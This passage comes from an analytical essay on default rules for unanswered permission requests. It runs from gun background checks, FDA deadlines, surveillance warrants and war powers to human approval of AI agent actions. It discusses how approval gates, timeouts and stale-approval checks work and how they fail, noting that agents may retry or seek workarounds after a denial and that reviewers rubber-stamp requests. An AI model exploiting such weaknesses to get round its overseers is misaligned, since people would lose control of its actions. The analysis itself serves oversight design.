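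One such sale was to Dylann Roof, who tried to buy a pistol in South Carolina in 2015. After an earlier arrest he had admitted to possessing drugs, which should have barred the sale, but the FBI examiner contacted the wrong local offices and never got the arrest report. The dealer heard nothing for three business days and handed over the gun. About two months later Roof used it to murder nine Black worshippers at Emanuel AME Church in Charleston. An examiner was already working on the request, so more reviewers might not have helped. More time might have, but only if somebody had found the right police department.

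Congress lengthened the window for younger buyers in 2022. When a buyer is under 21, the FBI must now contact state juvenile and mental health record offices and local police. If these checks turn up a possible problem in the first three business days, the dealer must wait until ten business days after the original request, unless the FBI clears the sale sooner (Department of Justice). After that, the default is again to allow the sale. By September 2024 the enhanced checks had stopped nearly 900 prohibited buyers. That number doesn't isolate the effect of the extra days, because the law also made the FBI search more records.

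### Whether the late checks are riskier

The formula for unanswered requests uses b, the share that the checker ought to refuse. The gun figures show how misleading it could be for a lawmaker to use the refusal rate among answered requests in place of b, even if that is the only rate the lawmaker knows.

In 2017 the FBI refused 103,985 sales out of about 8.6 million checks, or 1.2%. The share of prohibited buyers among late checks is harder to measure. The NRA (2019), which opposes a longer window, divided the 6,004 referrals for gun recovery by the 310,232 late checks, got 1.9%, and concluded that the other 98.1% of late sales might have gone to lawful buyers. The 1.9% is still higher than the overall refusal rate. But this calculation counts every buyer whose check the FBI never finished as lawful. It also leaves out prohibited buyers whose dealers waited for an answer, since there was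 no gun to recover.

Most late background checks never get a result. Everytown Research, part of another campaign for stricter gun laws, found that the FBI completed about a quarter of them from 2015 to 2019, or roughly 77,000 a year. According to Giffords, the FBI reported no final result for almost 74% of late checks in 2025.

Refusals are much more common among the late checks that the FBI did finish. The gun industry's trade association reports, using FBI data for 2013 to 2015, that 12% of delays beyond three business days ended in a refusal (NSSF, 2021). This figure probably covers only finished checks. If so, it fits the other numbers reasonably well, because 12% of 77,000 is about 9,200 refusals a year, and some of those buyers would never have received a gun.

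NSSF makes a doubtful comparison between the 12% and a 54% refusal rate for delayed checks that the FBI resolved within three days. It would suggest that the FBI catches the dangerous buyers early. But about one check in ten is delayed, and NSSF says 79% of delays end within three days. If more than half of those checks ended in refusal, the FBI would refuse over 4% of all buyers, and it refuses little more than 1%.

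Late checks are also likely to be riskier, because the kind of incomplete record that slows a check also makes the buyer more likely to be prohibited. Federal law bars people convicted of violent misdemeanours from owning guns if the victim was a partner or close relative, but not if the victim was a stranger. When a court record doesn't name the relationship, an FBI examiner has to ask a local court or police force, which takes days. Giffords cites a GAO finding that from 2006 to 2015, nearly a third of refusals for domestic violence misdemeanours took longer than three business days.

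The unfinished checks, if completed, could have led to refusal more or less often than the finished ones. A refusal needs evidence, so the FBI may close a case faster when it finds a conviction. The cases left open may then include many innocent people with badly kept records. But other cases may be open because a court lost the file that would have shown a conviction. The real refusal rate among late checks could be anywhere between the NRA's figure and NSSF's, or outside that range.

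### The formula with real numbers

By the same formula, default-deny does less harm if a wrongful sale (H) is more than (1 − b)/b times as bad as blocking a lawful one (D).

| How b is estimated | b | Default-deny is better if a wrongful sale is worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals among all checks, 2017 | 1.2% | 82 |
| Referrals among all late checks, 2017 | 1.9% | 51 |
| Referrals among all late checks, 2025 | 0.9% | 115 |
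| Refusals among late checks that the FBI finished, 2013–2015 | 12% | 7 |

The threshold varies about sixteenfold, mostly because the rows are based on different assumptions about the unfinished checks. In the two rows based on referrals, all buyers with unfinished checks count as lawful. The last row is based on the assumption that they resemble the buyers whose checks the FBI finished. On that assumption, about 37,000 of the 310,232 late checks in 2017 involved prohibited buyers.

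Even with a reliable estimate of b, somebody would have to put values on H and D. H is lower because few prohibited buyers commit a murder, and because one who can't get a gun from a dealer may find a private seller, who doesn't have to run a check under federal law. But the worst cases are irreversible, and a single one can involve nine deaths.

The loss to a lawful buyer depends on how long the block lasts. A two-week delay is a nuisance for most hunters, but someone with a violent former partner may need the gun that night. A strict default-deny rule would permanently refuse buyers whose checks never finish, even though no one had found a reason to refuse them. There were up to 191,388 such buyers in 2025. For this group, it is fair to warn of "an endless loop of delays", as an NRA official did when arguing against a 2019 bill for a longer window.

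The calculation also assumes that every late check leads to a sale under the current rule. Nobody knows how many do, because dealers don't have to tell the FBI when they sell after the deadline. If cautious dealers hold back the riskiest sales, the current rule does less harm than the table implies.

Extending the window from three business days to ten, the obvious compromise, might resolve most delayed checks and still miss many of the buyers the check is meant to stop. By NSSF's figures, the FBI resolves 79% of delayed checks within three business days and 94% within ten, so most lawful buyers would have their answer by then. But in a set of 2,519 sales to prohibited buyers, the FBI took an average of 25 business days to discover that it should have refused, according to Giffords. Congress has considered a longer window several times, and in 2019 the House passed a bill by Representative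 James Clyburn that would have extended it to ten business days. Congress.wiki's *Enhanced Background Checks Act of 2025* (2025) shows no progress on his latest version since he introduced it in June 2025.

Some states have gone further. Delaware makes dealers wait up to 25 days, and Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Utah bar the sale until the check clears. Comparing these states with others could in principle show how default refusal affects crime, but the comparison would have to account for the states' other gun laws and for guns brought in from elsewhere.

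### Drugs approved just before the deadline

A deadline can affect decisions even when missing it does not result in automatic approval. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and in return the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commits to acting on most applications by a target date. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market. The FDA can meet the target by either approving the drug or sending a letter refusing approval.

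Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline once the act was in force. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at other times:

| Problem after approval | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
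|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are very wide because companies withdraw few drugs for safety reasons, so the true effect on withdrawals might be small or very large. A discontinued dosage is also weaker evidence of danger, since a company may drop a dosage because it doesn't sell.

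FDA staff argued in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Carpenter and his colleagues replied that the link remained when they reran the analysis with corrected data. With so few withdrawals, moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other can change the result a lot.

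A longer 2012 study by Carpenter and three other co-authors, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may hinder discussion late in a review, which could plausibly explain the pattern. But difficult drugs also take longer to review, so some of the extra problems may come from the drugs themselves.

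The error-cost formula assumes that reviewers decide every answered request correctly, and this evidence bears on that assumption. If reviewers rush, a deadline leaves fewer requests unanswered but adds mistakes to the answered ones, even under default-deny. Reviewers can also react to the same pressure in the opposite way, by issuing protective denials.

### When the requester can choose what goes unread

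Gun buyers don't coordinate, and a prohibited buyer can't delay a check by making a county court lose a file or by flooding the FBI with a million requests. Even so, late checks are probably riskier than average. If an agency controls the order in which reviewers read its requests, the share of unanswered requests that should have been refused could be much higher than anything in the gun data. The data can't show how much higher, or whether an agency that has to face the same board every month would risk trying this.

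Chemical companies are more strategic, since they can withdraw a notice, agree to a suspension or lobby for a different law. But they don't control EPA's staff, whereas an executive that asks its own board for permission may control the board's budget and appointments. In none of the three programmes can a requester cut the reviewer's resources and then benefit when it fails to answer. Drug companies come closest through the fees they pay, but a single company can't cut the FDA's staff because it disliked a decision.

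These measurements are also of little help in judging secret requests. The public knows about sales to prohibited gun buyers because the FBI keeps checking after the deadline. If the fraud board stops reviewing a request when its 72 hours run out, nobody will find out whether pooling the 40,000 people's records was justified.

The board could estimate b by reading a few of the expired requests. Suppose an outside official draws 50 at random each month from the 4,100 that the overloaded board didn't reach. Reading them would take about a twentieth of the board's time. If the board would have refused 6 of the 50, its best estimate of b is 12%, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%. After a year and 600 requests, the margin would shrink to roughly three percentage points either way. The agency couldn't know in advance which requests the official would draw, so it would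 also risk discovery each time it hid a bad request among the others.

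## Temporary permission that ends unless it is approved

A board can learn from the requests it let expire by reading a sample of them, but that doesn't help an agency that can't wait for an answer. If a suspect is about to leave the country, a reply within 72 hours may come too late. Temporary permission lets the agency start at once, but the permission ends if nobody approves the action in time. American national emergencies, by contrast, continue unless somebody ends them. Surveillance law has used temporary permission for decades. The United States also uses it for war, where it has worked much less well.

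### Seven days to get a judge's order

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) normally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it taps a suspected spy's phone in the United States. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise the tap first, after concluding that agents need to start before they could obtain an order and that the facts would justify one. The government must tell a judge of the court when the Attorney General authorises the tap, and must apply for an order within seven days.

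Under the statute's text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, surveillance without an order ends when the agents have the information they wanted, when the judge refuses, or seven days after the authorisation, whichever comes first. The government has the same seven days to apply for an order. If the Attorney General authorises surveillance on 1 March and the government applies on 7 March, the judge has about a day to decide before the agents must stop. Because the surveillance ends if the judge does not answer in time, the government has a good reason to apply early.

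If no order follows, whether the judge refused or never answered, the government may not use the information in any trial, hearing or other official proceeding. This applies even if the agents stopped on the second day because they had what they wanted, so they need approval for what they have already learned as well as for continuing. Officials may not use information about Americans in any other way unless the person consents or the Attorney General approves its use because it indicates a threat of death or serious injury. This wider ban doesn't cover foreigners. The law has matching rules for physical searches (GovInfo) and for records of who called whom (CustomsMobile).

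Congress has lengthened the emergency period twice, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Few people can judge whether the government needed the extra time, because the Attorney General reports the number of emergency authorisations, and of later approvals and refusals, to committees of Congress, and the court's public statistics don't separate these cases from the rest. One of the few public figures is from 2003, when Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators that he had signed more than 170 emergency authorisations in a year. That was over three times the total for the 23 years before the attacks of September 2001. Use of an exception can therefore grow quickly, but the figure doesn't cover how often the court disagreed with Ashcroft.

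### Three working days in Britain

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must normally approve a warrant before officials can issue it. In an urgent case, officials can issue the warrant first and inform a commissioner, who must decide by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. The same rule covers hacking into phones and computers, which the act calls equipment interference (*Part 5 Equipment interference*).

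Three working days can be much longer than 72 hours. For a warrant issued on Wednesday 23 December 2026, the commissioner has until 30 December.

If a commissioner refuses to approve an urgent warrant, it ends and nobody can renew it. Missing the three-working-day deadline has neither effect under the act, but every urgent warrant expires after the fifth working day unless officials renew it with a commissioner's approval. If the commissioner never answers, the surveillance therefore stops two working days later than it would after a refusal on the last day. In 2020, when the pandemic threatened to leave too few commissioners at work, the government extended their deadline from three working days to nine. This was sensible for the commissioners, but it also let officials run an unapproved warrant for longer.

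After a refusal, officials must stop as soon as they reasonably can. The commissioner can order them to destroy what they collected or limit how they use it. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, anything they did before the warrant ended stays lawful, which protects officers who relied on the warrant in good faith. Section 181 of the Act also lets a commissioner authorise some further interference with equipment, for instance so that officials can get back into a device and switch off their own spyware.

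### Sixty days to end a war

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 applies the same idea to armed force. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent (Anderson 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). Unless Congress authorises the operation, the president must end it within 60 days of the report. The president can take up to 30 more days if the troops need that time to withdraw safely.

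Presidents of both parties have avoided the 60-day limit by reading "hostilities" narrowly. In 1993 the Clinton administration argued that the fighting in Somalia wasn't "sustained", and in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya didn't amount to hostilities (CBS News). The Biden administration treated each round of strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria as a separate event with its own 60 days. It also described its operations against the Houthis in Yemen as self-defence. Some of this is reasonable, since a single night of strikes ends long before the limit, but a president who counts each night separately can continue a campaign for more than 60 days without ever reaching the limit.

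The war with Iran was a much larger test:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| 2 March | President Trump reports to Congress, and the 60 days begin |
| 7 April | Ceasefire |
| 13 April | The US Navy begins to blockade Iran |
| 1 May | The 60 days end, and Trump tells Congress that hostilities "have terminated" |
| 7 May | American aircraft strike two Iranian ports |
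| 23 June | The Senate joins the House in voting to end the war |
| 10 July | The administration notifies Congress of new hostilities |
| 8 September | 60 days have passed since the July notice |
| 24 September | The Senate rejects another resolution to end the war |

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire" (PBS News, *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*, 2026). In effect, this lets the party that needs approval pause its own deadline. If fighting really has ended, there is nothing left for the law to stop, and a new attack months later might fairly start a new clock. But the resolution also covers situations where fighting is imminent, and Trump was threatening to resume it at any moment. The blockade also depended on force, and on 19 April American forces fired on an Iranian ship to disable its engine.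 *Letter to OLC* (2026), from Senator Kelly's office to the Justice Department's legal advisers, argues that the blockade itself counted as hostilities. An American official said that the strikes of 7 May hadn't restarted the war (Axios, *Trump upends Democrats' strategy on Iran war powers*, 2026).

The administration had also counted the conflict's length differently when that suited it. *The war clock never stopped*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites a late April memo in which the State Department described the conflict as "ongoing" since at least June 2025, even though that period included months of relative calm. About a week later, the administration claimed that a ceasefire of just over three weeks had ended the conflict.

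The July notice aimed to start the 60 days again (Ordoñez and Martínez (2026), in *Trump's Iran notice aims to reset war powers clock*). Even on that count the time ran out in early September, and the war went on. In mid-November, after voters had punished Trump's party for it, the president was still saying that it would continue, according to Zengerle (2026), in *Explainer-Can a new US Congress mean an end to the Iran war?*

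### Who can make it stop

Under the War Powers Resolution, it is up to the president to decide whether the time has run out and then to order the withdrawal. Anyone who disagrees needs the support of a court or a very large majority in Congress.

The vote of 23 June was the first time since 1973 that both houses had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities (Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The Senate passed the resolution by 50 to 48, and the White House said it had "no significance" (ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026)). The resolution never went to Trump to sign or veto, so under *Chadha* it probably was not binding. The House passed another resolution in September by 220 to 204 (AP's *US House votes for a third time to end the Iran war* (2026)), but the Senate rejected it by 49 to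 50 (CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (2026)).

The War Powers Resolution requires a president who wants to keep fighting after day 60 to win a majority in both houses of Congress. Presidents have needed only the 34 senators it takes to sustain a veto of a resolution to end the fighting, as under the rules for arms sales. A rule that ends permission unless it is approved therefore becomes default approval when no one enforces it.

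Courts have mostly not intervened. In 2000 an appeals court held that members of Congress had no standing, or legal right, to sue to enforce the limit (Washington Examiner's *The long unanswered question of the War Powers Act's constitutionality* (2026)). Soldiers have a better claim because the war endangers them personally. But the military can end a soldier's case by reassigning the soldier, and Anderson notes that professional soldiers may fear for their careers. The advocacy group NIAC Action sued on behalf of Iranian Americans on 24 September (Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War*). In July, Representative Gregory Meeks had proposed that the House require its Speaker, Mike Johnson, to sue (Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* (2026)). Johnson, a Republican ally of the president, showed no wish to involve Congress further.

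Anderson thinks that the limit still matters because presidents change their operations to look as if they comply, and because breaking it gives members of their own party a respectable reason to object. Senator Susan Collins switched her vote in April on these grounds. Neither her vote nor the majorities in June and September stopped the war. The majorities do suggest that the limit made the war politically harder to defend, although its cost and unpopularity could explain them just as well.

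Surveillance is easier to stop because the government usually needs somebody else's help. A FISA order can direct a phone company or a landlord to assist (GovInfo). After the seven days, a company that keeps helping without an order risks a lawsuit. But Congress can remove that risk, as it did in 2008 when it protected phone companies from lawsuits over their help with President Bush's warrantless surveillance programme.

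For war, the nearest equivalent is cutting off funds, which Congress did in 1973 to force an end to the bombing of Cambodia. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026), a summary of a briefing for congressional staff, discusses this precedent. At the briefing, Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, suggested that Congress should shorten the 60-day limit, define "hostilities", strengthen the funding cutoff and specify who may sue. A shorter limit would achieve little by itself, since the president ignored the 60-day one. The funding cutoff and the right to sue would do more, because they give people outside the executive branch a way to stop it.

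### What three days of access leave behind

Enforcing the end of a temporary permission isn't enough if the harm happens before then. People must also be able to undo the action and delete what it produces, the action must stop automatically when the permission ends, and renewals must be limited. The fraud agency's request to pool 40,000 people's records for 72 hours meets some of these conditions only with extra rules.

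Pooling the records is easy to undo, since the originals stay in their own databases, but acting on the result is harder to undo. Within an hour the system could flag 300 people, and by the second day investigators could be questioning their employers. If the board refuses on the third day, the employers will still know about the investigation. The temporary permission should therefore let the system pool and search the records, but not let the agency contact anybody or freeze a payment. If one of those steps can't wait, the agency should request it separately.

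Deletion is hard because results spread into lists, risk scores and emails. The system would have to log everything it produces and keep it in one locked store. A ban on use, like the one in FISA, helps with results that get out of the store, but it is difficult to enforce. An investigator who remembers that a claimant's phone spent every weekday at a building site can visit the site and write up the visit as routine work.

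Using AI can partly avoid this problem. If only the AI system reads the pooled records before the board approves, the agency can erase the system's working memory along with the file if approval never comes, and no person will have read the records. This works only if the agency hasn't trained a model on them, since removing particular records from a trained model is much harder than deleting a file.

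The permission should also end even if nobody at the agency remembers to act. Software can set an expiry time, but someone outside the agency should control it. Otherwise the agency could extend its own access, much as the administration declared that its own clock had stopped.

Without a limit on renewals, ten requests in a row would give the agency a month with the data. The British rule against renewing a refused warrant is a good start, but it should also cover requests that lapsed without an answer and repeat requests with minor changes, such as dropping 100 people from the list. The agency could also divide the 40,000 people into eight groups and claim an emergency for each, so the board should count overlapping requests together.

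The difference between these rules depends on how much is lost by waiting. As before, r is the share of requests that the board answers and b is the share it ought to refuse. Let h be the harm that a wrongful action does before it has to stop, and w the loss when a good request has to wait for its answer. If the board takes the full 72 hours, temporary permission causes an average loss of bh per request, because every bad request gets its three days even if the board refuses it. Default-deny causes an average loss of r(1 − b)w per request, because the good requests that the board answers have to wait. Good requests that never get an answer fail under both rules, so they don't affect the comparison.

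With b at 5% and r at 90%, temporary permission is better only if w is more than about a seventeenth of h. In the earlier example, a wrongful action did 100 units of harm and blocking a good one did 2. If half the harm comes in the first three days, h is 50, and temporary permission is better only if waiting does more than about 2.9 units of harm, which exceeds the 2 units from blocking a good action altogether. If locking up the results cuts h to 5, the threshold falls to about 0.3.

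An overloaded board makes temporary permission look worse. If the board answers only 18% of requests, w has to be nearly 30% of h, since bad requests still get three days of access while most good ones end without approval. This assumes a good action achieves nothing if it stops after three days, which is too pessimistic for tracing a payment, since that may take an afternoon. But the agency may also send requests it expects the board to refuse, because three days of access are all it needs.

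### Allowing less, or asking somebody else

A rule can also let a smaller version of the request go ahead when the overseer doesn't answer. The European Union does this with its budget. If the year begins without an approved budget, EU institutions can spend each month up to a twelfth of the previous year's amount under each heading, but no more than a twelfth of the amount in the new draft. Existing work can continue, but spending more still requires an agreement.

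The EU's limit depends partly on last year's budget, which nobody can change by asking for more. If the fraud agency automatically got half of whatever it requested when its overseer did not answer, it would ask for twice as much. The rule should specify the smaller permission in advance, such as an order to preserve the phone records without anyone reading them.

Another option is to pass the unanswered request to a second checker. In Italy, each public body must name a senior official who takes over when an office misses its deadline and must finish the case in half the original time. In England, an applicant can take an undecided planning application to a national inspectorate. Under Britain's surveillance law, officials can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to review a judicial commissioner's decision, but only if that decision was a refusal.

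A second checker is most useful when the board is away or has a tied vote, but it can't do much about overload. If the board leaves 4,100 requests unanswered in a month and a second office can read 900, 3,200 are still unanswered. The agency may also prefer the second checker, which would give it a reason to swamp the board with requests. The official who takes over should therefore be at least as independent as the board and shouldn't report to the head of the agency.

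The two options work well together because preserving the records reduces the harm from the extra delay. When the 72 hours end without an answer, the agency could keep a sealed copy of the phone records while a judge on call has another 24 hours to decide. If the judge doesn't answer either, the agency would have to delete the copy.

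## Unanswered requests from AI agents

Deleting the copy when nobody answers follows the computer security principle of *fail-safe defaults*, under which a system gives access only where somebody has explicitly granted it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists it as one of eight design principles.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that designers of a large system will overlook some files and some users. If the system denies access unless someone grants it, an oversight locks out a person who should have got in, and that person complains. But if the system allows access unless a rule forbids it, the oversight lets in someone who shouldn't be there and has no reason to report it.

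The principle therefore assumes that a wrongful refusal does little harm and that somebody soon notices it. This is usually true of a locked file, but less so when an AI agent asks permission to restart benefit payments that it stopped by mistake, because the claimants don't know there is a request to complain about.

A related principle from the same paper is that the system should check every access. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply it to agents in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources. They argue that software should check each action when the agent attempts it, instead of trusting the agent because somebody gave it broad access at the start. This requires many more checks, some of which need a person.

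### Four ways to handle a missing answer

Agent software in 2026 mostly does one of four things when a person doesn't answer. It refuses the action after a time limit, waits indefinitely, waits but sends a reminder, or passes the request to another reviewer.

Microsoft's tutorial, which gives a person 300 seconds to approve a transfer, recommends refusal if nobody answers. But its example allows any action that no rule mentions, so the agent can write files without asking anybody. If a programmer accidentally deletes the words "requires human approval" from the rule on transfers, the software refuses every transfer, and somebody will notice when a payment fails. If the programmer deletes the whole rule, every transfer goes through unreviewed. The example follows Saltzer and Schroeder for requests that reach a person but does the opposite for actions that nobody listed.

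Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, warns that without a time limit an agent can stall indefinitely when its reviewers are away. Its guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, suggests sending an overdue request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back on a safe action, which usually means blocking the request.

Many programs that run AI agents set no limit on how long they wait for an answer to an approval request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues 30 decisions involved in building a harness, the program around a language model that runs its tools and determines what it may do without asking. Joshi built a harness called Crewroom and tried out ten others. Joshi was able to observe how five of the ten handle an open approval request, and four of those five wait indefinitely.

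| If nobody answers | Example | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse after a time limit | Microsoft | Design advice with a worked example |
| Wait indefinitely | Four harnesses that Joshi tried | Joshi's notes, without version numbers or dates |
| Wait, with one reminder | An option in Joshi's catalogue | A test that Crewroom never answers for the person, but no evidence that reminders get more answers |
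| Pass to another reviewer, then usually refuse | AWS | Design advice without test results |

### Why a timer shouldn't answer

Under Joshi's rule, a running harness must never answer an approval request automatically. Refusing after a time limit keeps the work moving, but it "answers for the person", so the log shows a refusal that nobody made and the agent acts on it. An agent that reads only "denied" may retry or look for a workaround, so Joshi wants every refusal to name its source, for example a person, a rule, or the fact that nobody was there. Similarly, if the program sends "cancel" for an open request as it shuts down, the agent may later mistake this for the person's decision.

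The rule covers only work that a person started. If a schedule or another agent started the work, Joshi would have the harness refuse the request at once, with a message that nobody is present. A fraud system that starts automatically at 3 a.m. would get an immediate refusal, while one that an investigator started before going home would wait all night.

Waiting and refusing are both forms of default-deny, since neither lets the action happen. But a refusal closes the request and frees the agent to do something else, whereas a waiting request blocks the task and can still be approved days later. If the log and the agent both receive "expired, nobody answered" when a request times out, that would meet much of Joshi's objection to time limits, because the software hasn't attributed a decision to anyone. A time limit with this label may suit a government office better than an endless wait, especially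 when a claimant needs the result.

Joshi marks the instant refusal of unwatched work as only "believed", but marks the ban on automatic answers as tested, meaning that Crewroom passed a test of it. The test shows that the software works as Joshi designed it. Nobody has tested whether people decide better when requests wait for them.

### Approvals that come too late

Suppose the fraud agency's AI system asks on Monday to freeze a claimant's payment because the address doesn't match the tax records. On Tuesday the claimant sends proof of having moved. On Thursday a reviewer reaches Monday's request and approves it. The approval made sense given Monday's facts, but the freeze would now be wrong.

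*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a design that guards against such stale approvals. The software puts each request into a standard form and computes a digital fingerprint of it, so requests that differ only in the order of their fields count as the same. It then applies the current policy, which can allow the action, deny it or defer it to a human. The decision record includes the policy's version number and a fingerprint of the system's state. The component that carries out actions accepts only a signed approval that matches the request, the policy version and the state. In Fatmi's example, the policy defers an email to a human. When the software evaluates the same email again after the policy has become stricter or the state has changed, it denies the request.

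How well this works depends on what the second fingerprint covers. If it covers the agency's whole database, any unrelated change cancels the approval, and the reviewer has to start again. If it covers only the size of the payment, the claimant's proof does not cancel the approval. Someone has to choose which facts an approval depends on. In this case they are the address, the payment and any documents that have arrived since the request. If none of these has changed, the software can go ahead on Thursday. Otherwise the request should go back to the reviewer.

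Fatmi tested the design on a single computer with artificial requests. All 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy failed. In 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, the software denied or deferred the action every time. Fatmi combines denials and deferrals in one figure, so it is unclear how many requests were closed and how many were left open. In normal running, about 7 in 10,000 attempts still counted as actions without a valid approval. Fatmi attributes these to faults introduced on purpose, but they are hard to square with the claim that nothing can bypass the check. No human reviewers took part, so the tests didn't measure how well people would handle the returned requests.

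### Twenty reviewers and 10,000 requests

None of these designs gives reviewers more time. Suppose an agency has 20 reviewers who each spend five minutes on a request and work eight hours a day without a break. Each reviewer answers 96 requests a day, and together they answer 1,920. If the agency's AI agents send 10,000 requests a day, 8,080 of them get no answer.

With the same assumptions as before (5% of requests deserve refusal, and reviewers read in random order without mistakes), the first day looks like this:

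| Rule for unanswered requests | Actions that go ahead | Wrongful actions | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-allow | 9,904 | 404 | 0 |
| Default-deny | 1,824 | 0 | 7,676 |
| Wait indefinitely | 1,824 | 0 | 7,676 so far |
| Temporary permission | 10,000 start, 1,824 continue | 500 start | 7,676 cut short |
| Second team of 20, then default-deny | 3,648 | 0 | 5,852 |

If agents wait indefinitely for an answer, the result looks like default-deny on the first day, but the queue keeps growing. After five days it holds 40,400 requests, which would take the reviewers 21 working days to clear even if the agents sent nothing more. Many approvals would be out of date by the time the reviewers gave them. Sending one reminder for each overdue request would give the reviewers another 8,080 messages a day.

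Requests can also expire on a quiet day if many arrive at once. Microsoft's limit is 300 seconds, so a reviewer who takes five minutes has to start reading a request the moment it arrives. If 50 requests arrive together, the 20 reviewers finish 20 in time and the other 30 expire.

The agency would need 105 reviewers to read every request at five minutes each. With only 20, it could clear the queue if they spent 58 seconds on each request. Reviewers who see thousands of requests waiting may speed up without being told to.

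### Approving without reading

Software developers already work under similar pressure, because AI agents that write code keep asking them for permission. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 developers between June and August 2026, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then ran a survey in which 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time.

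The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media and the researchers' own contacts. People also tend to overstate how careful they are. Developers can undo many of an agent's mistakes, so they may have good reason to approve requests quickly. Officials who review requests to freeze benefits might read more carefully, though no comparable survey of them seems to exist.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of requests if 5% deserved refusal. The relevant measure is the share of bad requests that reviewers catch.

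An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, comes closer to measuring this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped. A default for unanswered requests does not apply in such cases, because the person answered.

A written default-deny rule can become default-allow in practice when reviewers approve requests without reading them. If the 20 reviewers approve all 10,000 requests this way, all 500 bad ones go ahead. Under an open default-allow rule, with careful reading of 1,920 requests, 404 bad ones go ahead. Reflexive approval is therefore worse than the default-allow the agency meant to avoid, and it also leaves a log that records a named official's approval of every action.

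Quick reading can do less harm than careful reading if reviewers still catch enough bad requests. With the earlier values of 100 units of harm for a wrongful action and 2 for blocking a good one, careful reading under default-deny causes 7,676 × 2 = 15,352 units of harm a day. If reviewers instead spend 58 seconds on each request, approve every good one and catch a share c of the bad ones, the daily harm is 500 × (1 − c) × 100 units, which is lower if c is above about 69%. An agency therefore needs to know what share of bad requests its reviewers catch at different speeds.

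An agency could check whether its overseers are reading requests by planting test requests that any careful reader would refuse. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff watch. The tests take up some reading time, but without them the agency can't tell whether a day without refusals means that the requests were harmless or that nobody read them.

### When a weapon loses contact

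An armed drone over a battlefield may have no working link to its operator, perhaps because the enemy is jamming it. Unlike an overloaded or tired reviewer, the operator then cannot receive the drone's request. Nobody can send a late approval or an order to stop either, so the designers must decide in advance what the drone may do.

The U.S. Senate's text of the HALO Act, the bill that would also have senior officials approve autonomous weapons, sets a rule for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones and crewless boats. If communications fail or degrade, the weapon must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. It could still finish an attack on a tank that an operator chose before the link failed.

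The rule may leave a large gap by seeming to let an operator select a whole class of targets before launch. Besides individual targets, it mentions "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator hasn't previously selected. If an operator chose "tanks of this model", the drone could arguably keep finding and attacking such tanks after losing contact. Congress could close the gap by requiring the operator to have selected the individual target or a particular group, such as one column of tanks.

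The rule would partly restore an older one. In 2012 a Department of Defense directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after losing contact. The directive that replaced it, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such clause. It requires a weapon to finish its attacks within limits of time and area that fit its commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator, and without a link it can only break off. But the directive doesn't require a weapon that has lost contact to stop choosing targets while it stays within those limits.

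| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule for lost contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weapons it covers | Semi-autonomous, on unmanned platforms | None | Autonomous and semi-autonomous, on unmanned platforms |
| New targets after losing contact | Forbidden | Possible within the weapon's limits | Forbidden unless an operator selected them earlier |

The 2023 directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against. But it adds that minimising failures doesn't mean reducing risk "by never engaging targets", which in effect rejects a blanket default-deny rule. This wording may not last, because the presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive also requires a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

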